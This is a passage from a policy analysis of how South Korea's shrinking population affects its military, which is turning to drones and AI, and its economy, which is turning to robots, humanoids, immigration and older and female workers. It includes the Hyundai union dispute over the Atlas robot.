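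Small drones require less training. A motivated Ukrainian student can learn to fly a first-person-view (FPV) drone, which the pilot steers through its camera, in about 30 days. But Jung thinks the South's plan will fail because the Army won't have enough people to teach these skills. In 2024 the Army filled only 3,400 of its 8,100 openings for new NCOs, or 42%, down from 95% in 2020. Over the same period, early departures of Army NCOs rose from 1,147 to 2,480 a year. Jung runs a counter-drone company and so has a commercial interest in the subject, but these figures come from data given to parliament. The best counterargument is that one operator may eventually control several machines, which the Army wants but has not yet shown under realistic conditions.

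Jamming can disrupt any drone that needs a radio link, and a cyberattack on the control station can ground working aircraft. Both armies in Ukraine now fly some drones on fibre-optic cables, which jamming does not affect, but the cable limits where the drone can go. A more autonomous drone can carry on after it loses contact, though nobody can then correct its mistakes.

Parts are another weak point. Nearly nine in ten small commercial drones in South Korea come from abroad, mostly from China. The ministry requires domestic core components for its training drones, but Jung doubts that Korean firms can make enough. Although they are strong in car batteries, they are weak in the light motors, lithium-polymer cells and flight controllers that small drones use. He expects that if China stopped exports during a crisis, replacing lost drones would take months instead of weeks.

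Robots may be less exposed. According to an International Institute for Strategic Studies analysis that UNDEF reproduced, Korean robotics firms largely use domestic components. That looks optimistic next to the government figures in *Mapping South Korea's Defence Industrialisation in the Age of Smart Technologies* (Sharma, 2025), which show a local share of 44% and a goal of almost 80% by 2030. South Korea has the industry to close the gap, given time and steady orders.

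The soldiers, though, are leaving years before the main deliveries of combat drones. The Ministry of National Defense estimated in 2025 that the armed forces were 50,000 people short of full readiness, according to Siow in *South Korea's birth rate battles erode its military might*. In *국방혁신 4.0*, from 2022, the ministry admitted that reforms since 2006 had made the forces lighter but had done little to replace quantity with advanced weapons. This time, the ministry has almost a decade to test the machines before the conscript pool falls steeply again.

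### What drones have replaced in Ukraine

Ukraine offers the best evidence that drones can make up for some missing firepower. By Yang's figures, it made about 800,000 drones in 2023, two million in 2024 and four million in 2025, and aimed for eight million in 2026. Ukrainian officials attribute roughly 60% of Russia's battlefield losses to FPV drones. Even if that figure is too high, drones have made a strip 10 to 20 kilometres deep beyond the front line so dangerous that almost any visible movement can bring an attack. Ukraine's smaller army has used this to slow Russia's larger one, and South Korea hopes to do the same to North Korea's.

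Drones have not removed the need for soldiers. Ukraine lowered its mobilisation age from 27 to 25 in 2024 to find more troops, and Zelensky said in January 2025 that it had 880,000, almost twice as many as South Korea. Russia has one of the world's largest drone forces, but it still brought in North Korean infantry. Using drones also takes people. One volunteer-run programme, Victory Drones, had trained more than 150,000 Ukrainian military personnel by mid-2025. In its reserve-forces policy for 2026–2040, the South Korean ministry also draws the lesson that reserves matter.

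South Korea is also planning on a much smaller scale than Ukraine. Yang puts its present fleet at about 1,200 drones. If that is the baseline for the target of thirty times as many by 2040, the South would have about 36,000, which Ukraine could make in a little over three days at its 2025 rate. A peacetime army does not need a wartime stockpile, and drones age quickly, so buying millions now would be wasteful. But without a large stockpile, the South would need factories that could increase production within weeks, and Yang criticises the ministry for paying too little attention to this.

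South Korea has the advantage of a shorter line to defend. Ukraine's front is more than 1,000 kilometres long, at least four times the length of the Korean border, so even 350,000 troops would give the South more soldiers per kilometre than Ukraine has. The South has also had seventy years to fortify its border. Ukraine's experience therefore supports relying on a smaller army behind a prepared line if it has a great many drones, but much less so if it has only a modest number.

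### Error, speed and escalation

Faster detection and strikes could make a war easier to win but also more likely. In *South Korean Military-AI Integration*, Suon Choi (2026) describes three ways they could raise the risk of war. An AI system could mistakenly detect an attack and lead commanders to respond. Rapid decisions could leave less time to talk to the other side. And because the systems depend on networks, a limited attack on one hub could disable many of them, and Seoul or Washington might mistake it for the start of a larger attack.

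Choi, a researcher at KIDA, worries most about nuclear weapons. South Korea's "three-axis" system combines strikes on missiles before launch, missile defence, and massive retaliation, and the military wants AI in all three. If the North believed the South could find and destroy its nuclear weapons, it might use them early. The North has already adopted a law that increases the threat of first use.

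Choi's argument is theoretical, since no AI error has yet caused a clash in Korea. But the plan does involve a tradeoff, because getting better at finding launchers makes the South safer from a planned attack and may make the North more nervous in a crisis. Keeping a human in charge, as the Army did in its October exercise, helps with errors but less with speed, because a commander with two minutes to decide will probably accept the software's recommendation. Choi suggests joint safeguards with the United States and better crisis communication. She also thinks that accurate AI monitoring of the DMZ could calm tensions by reducing false alarms, a use that fits the border plan well.

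### What the alliance changes

To deter a nuclear attack, South Korea relies on extended deterrence, the American promise to defend it with nuclear weapons if necessary. Neither conscripts nor drones could replace that promise. The number of American troops in the country matters less than the promise does. It has been about 28,500 for years, less than a third as many as the South plans to cut from its own forces. The troops matter mainly because of the aircraft, intelligence and reinforcements that come with them.

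Automation makes intelligence more important because a smaller force needs earlier warning of an attack. The United States has reportedly restricted some of the intelligence it shares about the North after a dispute over Seoul's disclosure of North Korean nuclear sites, according to the opinion piece *Wartime Operational Control* (Kim, 2026). Shin Beom-chul, a former vice defence minister, has questioned whether South Korea is expanding its own surveillance quickly enough.

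The allies are also arguing over who would command in a war. An American general would now lead the combined forces, but Lee wants to transfer this wartime operational control to a South Korean before his term ends in 2030. Under a 2015 agreement, the South must first be able to lead the combined defence and respond to the North's nuclear and missile threats, and the regional security environment must allow the change. Kang says all three conditions have been met. General Xavier Brunson, the US commander in Korea, wants new standards because the threat has grown. Seoul is aiming for 2028 or earlier, while Brunson has mentioned early 2029, according to *Seoul pushes back against US signal for OPCON transfer delay* (Bahk, 2026).

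The two governments have not agreed on a year for the OPCON transfer and have postponed their annual defence talks to early 2027 (Bahk, 2026, *Seoul expects substantive progress on OPCON transfer at early 2027 defense talks*). They have not settled the future command structure either. Washington has reportedly suggested separate, parallel commands, but the ministry denied on 7 December that the two sides had agreed on this (The Korea Herald, 2026, *S. Korea says post-OPCON transition command setup with US still undecided*).

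The case for a smaller force depends on sharing sensor data and target lists quickly, which separate commands would make harder. The South is adding AI to the computer network the allies use to command their combined forces, but Choi reports that it does not expect the new version to be operational until 2029. If command transfers in 2028, as Seoul wants, a South Korean general would take over before the system is ready.

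## Can robots and AI make up for missing workers?

The supply of civilian workers is also shrinking, though more slowly than the supply of soldiers. South Korea had 35.87 million people aged 15 to 64 in November 2025, 392,000 fewer than a year earlier, according to 조 (2026) in *생산연령인구 첫 70%대 붕괴…고령인구는 20%대 첫 진입*. The total population grew by 12,000 over the same period because the number of foreigners rose by 66,000 while the number of Koreans fell by 54,000.

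Statistics Korea projected in December 2023 that the working-age population would fall to 16.58 million in 2072, less than half its present size, according to JIBS's *2072년 생산연령인구 1,658명까지↓*. Fifty-year projections depend heavily on future births, so the figure for 2042 is more useful. By then there would be 25.73 million Koreans and 2.36 million foreigners of working age, according to Daum's *Korea's working-age population to fall by 10 million in 2042*. The total of 28.1 million is 24% lower than in 2022. Output per person of working age would have to rise by about 1.4% a year just to keep the economy the same size.

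### Growth with fewer workers

South Korea has managed more than that in the past. Its economy grew by 3.3% a year between 2010 and 2019, according to slides published in 2026 by RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute. Investment in buildings and machines contributed 1.8 percentage points of that growth. Total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra labour and capital do not explain, contributed another 0.7 points.

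Both are now slowing. In December 2024 the Bank of Korea forecast that potential growth, the pace the economy can keep up without overheating, would fall from about 2% to 0.6% a year in 2045–49, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Potential Growth Rate Expected to Plunge to Low to Mid 1% Range*. In May 2025 the Korea Development Institute (KDI), a state think tank, forecast only 0.1% a year in the 2040s, according to the same newspaper's *South Korea's Potential Growth Rate to Hover Around 0% in the 2040s*.

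KDI also modeled a case where AI and economic reforms raise productivity growth from 0.6% to 0.9% a year. Economic growth in the 2040s would then be 0.5%, and income per head in 2050 would be about $53,000 instead of $48,000. In this forecast, AI slows the decline but doesn't stop it. However, KDI assumed the extra 0.3 points, which may well be too low given how fast AI has improved since.

### What robot density measures

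South Korea starts with more factory robots for its size than any other country. The usual measure is robot density:

robot density = industrial robots in use ÷ manufacturing employees × 10,000

South Korea's latest robot density figure is 1,220, for 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia and Americas*. Singapore is second with 818 and Germany third with 449. The world average is 132.

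Robot density is a poor measure of how much human work robots have taken over in South Korea. It covers only manufacturing, which employs about 15% of the country's workers, and leaves out farms, building sites, hospitals and offices. South Korea also specialises in electronics and cars, the two industries that buy the most robots. A country with the same technology but more food processing would have a much lower density. Some robots also do work that people never did by hand, such as moving silicon wafers around a sealed chip plant.

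The figure also rises when workers leave. Suppose an industry has 100,000 employees and 12,000 robots, a density of 1,200. If 10,000 employees retire and the firms neither replace them nor buy any robots, the density rises 11%, to 1,333, even though the industry has no more robots than before.

Changes in how governments count employees can affect robot density even more. The federation's previous edition, *Global Robot Density in Factories Doubled in Seven Years* (2024), gave a world average of 162 and ranked China third. A year later, after the federation switched to newer Chinese employment data, the average was 132 and China ranked 22nd, although China had installed more robots in 2024 than the rest of the world combined.

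### Does ageing lead to automation?

The best-known study of this question is *Demographics and Automation* (2022), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. They argue that middle-aged workers do most of the manual work in factories, so when a country ages, these workers become scarce and expensive and firms buy machines instead. They compared countries' robot purchases since the early 1990s with the change in the ratio of workers over 55 to those aged 21 to 55. Ageing alone accounted for about 35% of the differences between countries. To check for other causes, such as migration towards booming economies, they also predicted each country's ageing from its birth rates decades earlier, and the result held.

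So South Korea's robots are partly a response to its ageing population, but it is harder to say whether they make up for it. An earlier paper by the same authors, from 2017, found that ageing countries had not grown more slowly per head since 1990, and suggested automation as the reason. That is encouraging, but South Korea is ageing faster than almost any country in their data. Growth per head is also a poor guide to whether a particular hospital or farm can find staff.

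Recent Korean research suggests that AI software is used least in many of the jobs where workers are missing. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) reports that 51.8% of surveyed workers used generative AI for their jobs. Use was common among professionals, managers and office staff, and much rarer among manual, sales and service workers. The Bank of Korea published the same adoption rate in August 2025 and estimated that the tools saved 3.8% of working time, about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. Today's models can do a lot more than those of mid-2025, so the saving has probably grown, but mostly for people who work at a desk.

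Using pension records, the Bank of Korea found in October 2025 that people aged 15 to 29 held 211,000 fewer jobs than three years before, and that 208,000 of the lost jobs were in the industries most exposed to AI. People in their fifties gained about as many jobs as the young lost. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026) cites the bank's explanation that employers find it hard to cut the pay of existing staff, so they adjust by not hiring new people. The paper also reports that job postings in information technology fell by 43% between 2023 and 2024, and that only 4.4% were for beginners.

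Young South Koreans seem to be getting fewer job offers in the occupations many of them trained for, even though the country is running out of young workers and other employers can't fill their vacancies. AI is unlikely to be the only cause. There are fewer young people each year, and technology firms had hired heavily during the pandemic.

### Factories and humanoids

The government is backing machines that can do physical work. In April 2025 the industry ministry launched the K-Humanoid Alliance with about 40 companies and universities, and expected public and private investment of more than 1 trillion won (about $700 million) by 2030. Its target for 2028 was a robot that weighs less than 60 kilograms and can lift 20 kilograms. In September 2025 the ministry added a wider alliance for AI in manufacturing, known as M.AX, with about 1,000 members. One of its aims was to increase AI factory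 projects from 102 to more than 500 by 2030. These targets cover machines and projects, so meeting them would not show how many vacancies the machines had filled.

Hyundai Motor Group has the most ambitious plan of any Korean company. It owns Boston Dynamics, the American maker of the humanoid robot Atlas. In September 2026, it opened a centre in the US state of Georgia to train Atlas in a copy of a car plant (Lee, 2026, *Hyundai Motor Group opens robot training center in US*). The 2028 dates in the table come from Carscoops' *Hyundai Settles With Striking Workers Worried Robots Will Take Their Jobs* (2026).

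| Machine and task | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Conventional industrial robots | In routine use |
| Boston Dynamics' Spot and Stretch robots | In use by customers in several industries |
| Atlas, sorting parts in the training centre | In training; centre in full operation since September 2026 |
| Atlas, sorting parts at the Georgia car plant | Planned for 2028 |
| Atlas, assembling parts | Goal for 2030 |
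| About 25,000 Atlas robots at Hyundai and Kia plants worldwide | Planned "over the next few years" |

By October, Hyundai was speeding up its plans to mass-produce and sell its Atlas humanoid robot and had set up a team to run its robotics strategy worldwide, according to Tsai (2026), in *Hyundai creates RX team to accelerate Atlas humanoid robot production*. But no humanoid yet does a regular job on Hyundai's Korean production lines, and the first ones are going to America.

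The number of robots is also small compared with the shortage. If all 25,000 worked in South Korea, and each ran around the clock and did the work of three people, they would replace 75,000 workers, about a fifth of one year's decline in the working-age population. The planned American factory, which could make up to 30,000 robots a year, would matter more if it ran at full capacity for a decade and sent many of them to South Korea.

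### The Hyundai strike

Hyundai's Korean workers are worried about their jobs. In January 2026 their union said it would not allow any robot into a plant without its agreement. By June it was preparing to use a strike to win protection against Hyundai's Atlas robot, according to *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment* (Lee, 2026). Hyundai replied in July that the union's current demands were about pay and conditions, and that Atlas would start only in the United States (Darth Sahara, 2026, *Hyundai заявила, что внедрение гуманоидных роботов не связано с бастующими рабочими*).

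Hyundai Motor's union went on strike 15 times between 13 July and 21 August, for 60 hours in total, including its first full-day strike in ten years. *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 타결…성과급 400%+1270만원* (최, 2026) lists the main disputes as pay, bonuses, the reinstatement of dismissed workers and the retirement age, but not robots. Robots were a real grievance but probably not the main one, and headlines that called it a strike against robots exaggerated their role.

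Union members approved a settlement with 61.55% of the votes cast. In it, the union accepted that robotics and "physical AI" (AI that controls machines) are essential to Hyundai's competitiveness. Hyundai promised to share its progress on new technology and to hire 200 production workers in late 2027 and 300 in 2028, according to *현대차·기아, 임단협 잠정합의…파업·진통 딛고 '맞손'* (홍, 2026). *로봇 공장 만든다면서 생산직 500명 채용···현대차 노사 묘한 타협* (권 and 황, 2026) describes this as a trade of automation for job security.

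The deal would be fairly loose, since the reported terms set no limit on the number of robots. If more than 500 workers retire over those two years, Hyundai can shrink its workforce without dismissing anyone. Automation ought to work this way in an ageing country, though it helps only the people who already have the jobs.

### Where workers are hardest to find

Care is likely to have the largest shortage of workers. In March 2024 the Bank of Korea estimated that the country was short of 190,000 care workers in 2022 and would be short of 610,000 to 1.55 million by 2042. Sensors can alert carers when an old person falls, and lifting aids can reduce the strain on carers' backs. But washing, feeding and dressing still have to be done by a person, and a robot that did them badly could injure the person being cared for.

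How far machines can make up for missing farm workers depends on the crop. Machines already do nearly all the work in rice fields, but farmers still plant and pick many vegetables by hand. They rely on seasonal workers from abroad. An official at the statistics office told 조 that the growing number of these workers is one reason the foreign population is rising.

Shipyards are a better prospect for robots, because welding is repetitive and the yards belong to large companies that can pay for development. HD Hyundai, the country's biggest shipbuilder, and the American start-up Persona AI agreed in 2025 to develop a humanoid welding robot, with a prototype due by the end of 2026 and field use from 2027. Until it works, the yards will keep recruiting foreign welders. Building sites are harder for robots, since the layout changes every day and several trades share the same space.

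Small manufacturers are unusual because the technology they need already exists. By 2022, government subsidies had put "smart factory" systems into about 30,000 small firms, but most were basic systems that record production data and don't take over any of the workers' tasks. A small workshop that makes many different parts in short runs can't spread the cost of a robot and its programming over as many units as Hyundai can. Cheaper robots that need less programming could make automation affordable for these workshops sooner than humanoids will.

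### Immigrants, older workers and women

Immigration works fastest, but the planned numbers are modest. By 2042, the number of working-age foreigners is projected to rise by 890,000 while the number of working-age Koreans falls by 9.5 million, so newcomers would make up for about 9% of the loss. Even the statistics office's high estimate is only 2.94 million working-age foreigners, about 580,000 more than its main estimate.

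Nearly 40% of people over 65 have a job, a record, according to *2026년 65세 이상, 전체인구 21%… 2050년에는 40% 넘어설 듯* (권, 2026). The working-age figures leave out these workers, who number more than four million, so the labour force will shrink less than those figures suggest. But many older South Koreans presumably work because they have to, since their relative poverty rate is the highest in the OECD.

Employers can make staff retire at 60. Raising that age would keep experienced people in better jobs for longer, and 세계일보's *[사설] 70% 밑돈 생산연령인구… 정년 연장 사회적 대타협을* (2026) called for a national agreement on it. Hyundai has agreed to a later retirement age once the law changes. But pay rises with seniority, which makes older staff expensive. The Bank of Korea estimated in April 2025 that after the retirement age rose to 60 in 2016, each additional older worker employed came with 0.4 to 1.5 fewer young workers.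 KDI therefore wants to loosen the link between pay and seniority as well, which unions are likely to resist.

Raising women's employment could add more workers than immigration is expected to. About 62% of women aged 15 to 64 had jobs in 2024, compared with 77% of men. If women worked at the same rate as men, there would be about two million more workers in 2042. The working-age population will have fallen by 8.7 million by then, which at today's employment rate means about six million fewer workers, so women could make up about a third of the loss. However, few countries have completely closed the gap between men's and women's employment, and mothers can work more only if somebody else looks after children and the elderly. South Korea is already short of carers.

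Estimates of the effect on growth vary widely. The Bank of Korea expects only 0.1 percentage points a year from making women and older people more productive, against 0.7 from higher productivity across the economy. The Korea Economic Research Institute, which big business funds, puts the gain from a larger labour supply at 0.4 to 0.8 points, according to The Asia Business Daily's *South Korean Economy in the 2060s 'Negative'*. The bank's lower figure and the institute's estimate could both be right, because the bank is measuring the effect of using workers better and the institute the effect of having more of them.

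### Competing for specialists

Automation also needs people to build, install and repair the machines, and industry and the armed forces are already competing for the few who can. Besides drone operators, the forces need specialists in networks, satellites, cyber defence and electronic warfare. Song argues that the forces will have to offer better pay, careers and training to attract them.

A country can lack software specialists even while beginners can't find work in IT. This is probably because firms want experienced people and have cut back on training new ones, which saves money now but will make the shortage worse in ten years.

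This gives the armed forces a chance to recruit young programmers. A 20-year-old programmer with no job offers has more reason to consider four or five years as a technical NCO than one with several, and would leave with the experience that employers ask for. Industry would then gain a trained specialist, and the Army would have to find a replacement unless it paid enough to persuade the programmer to stay.
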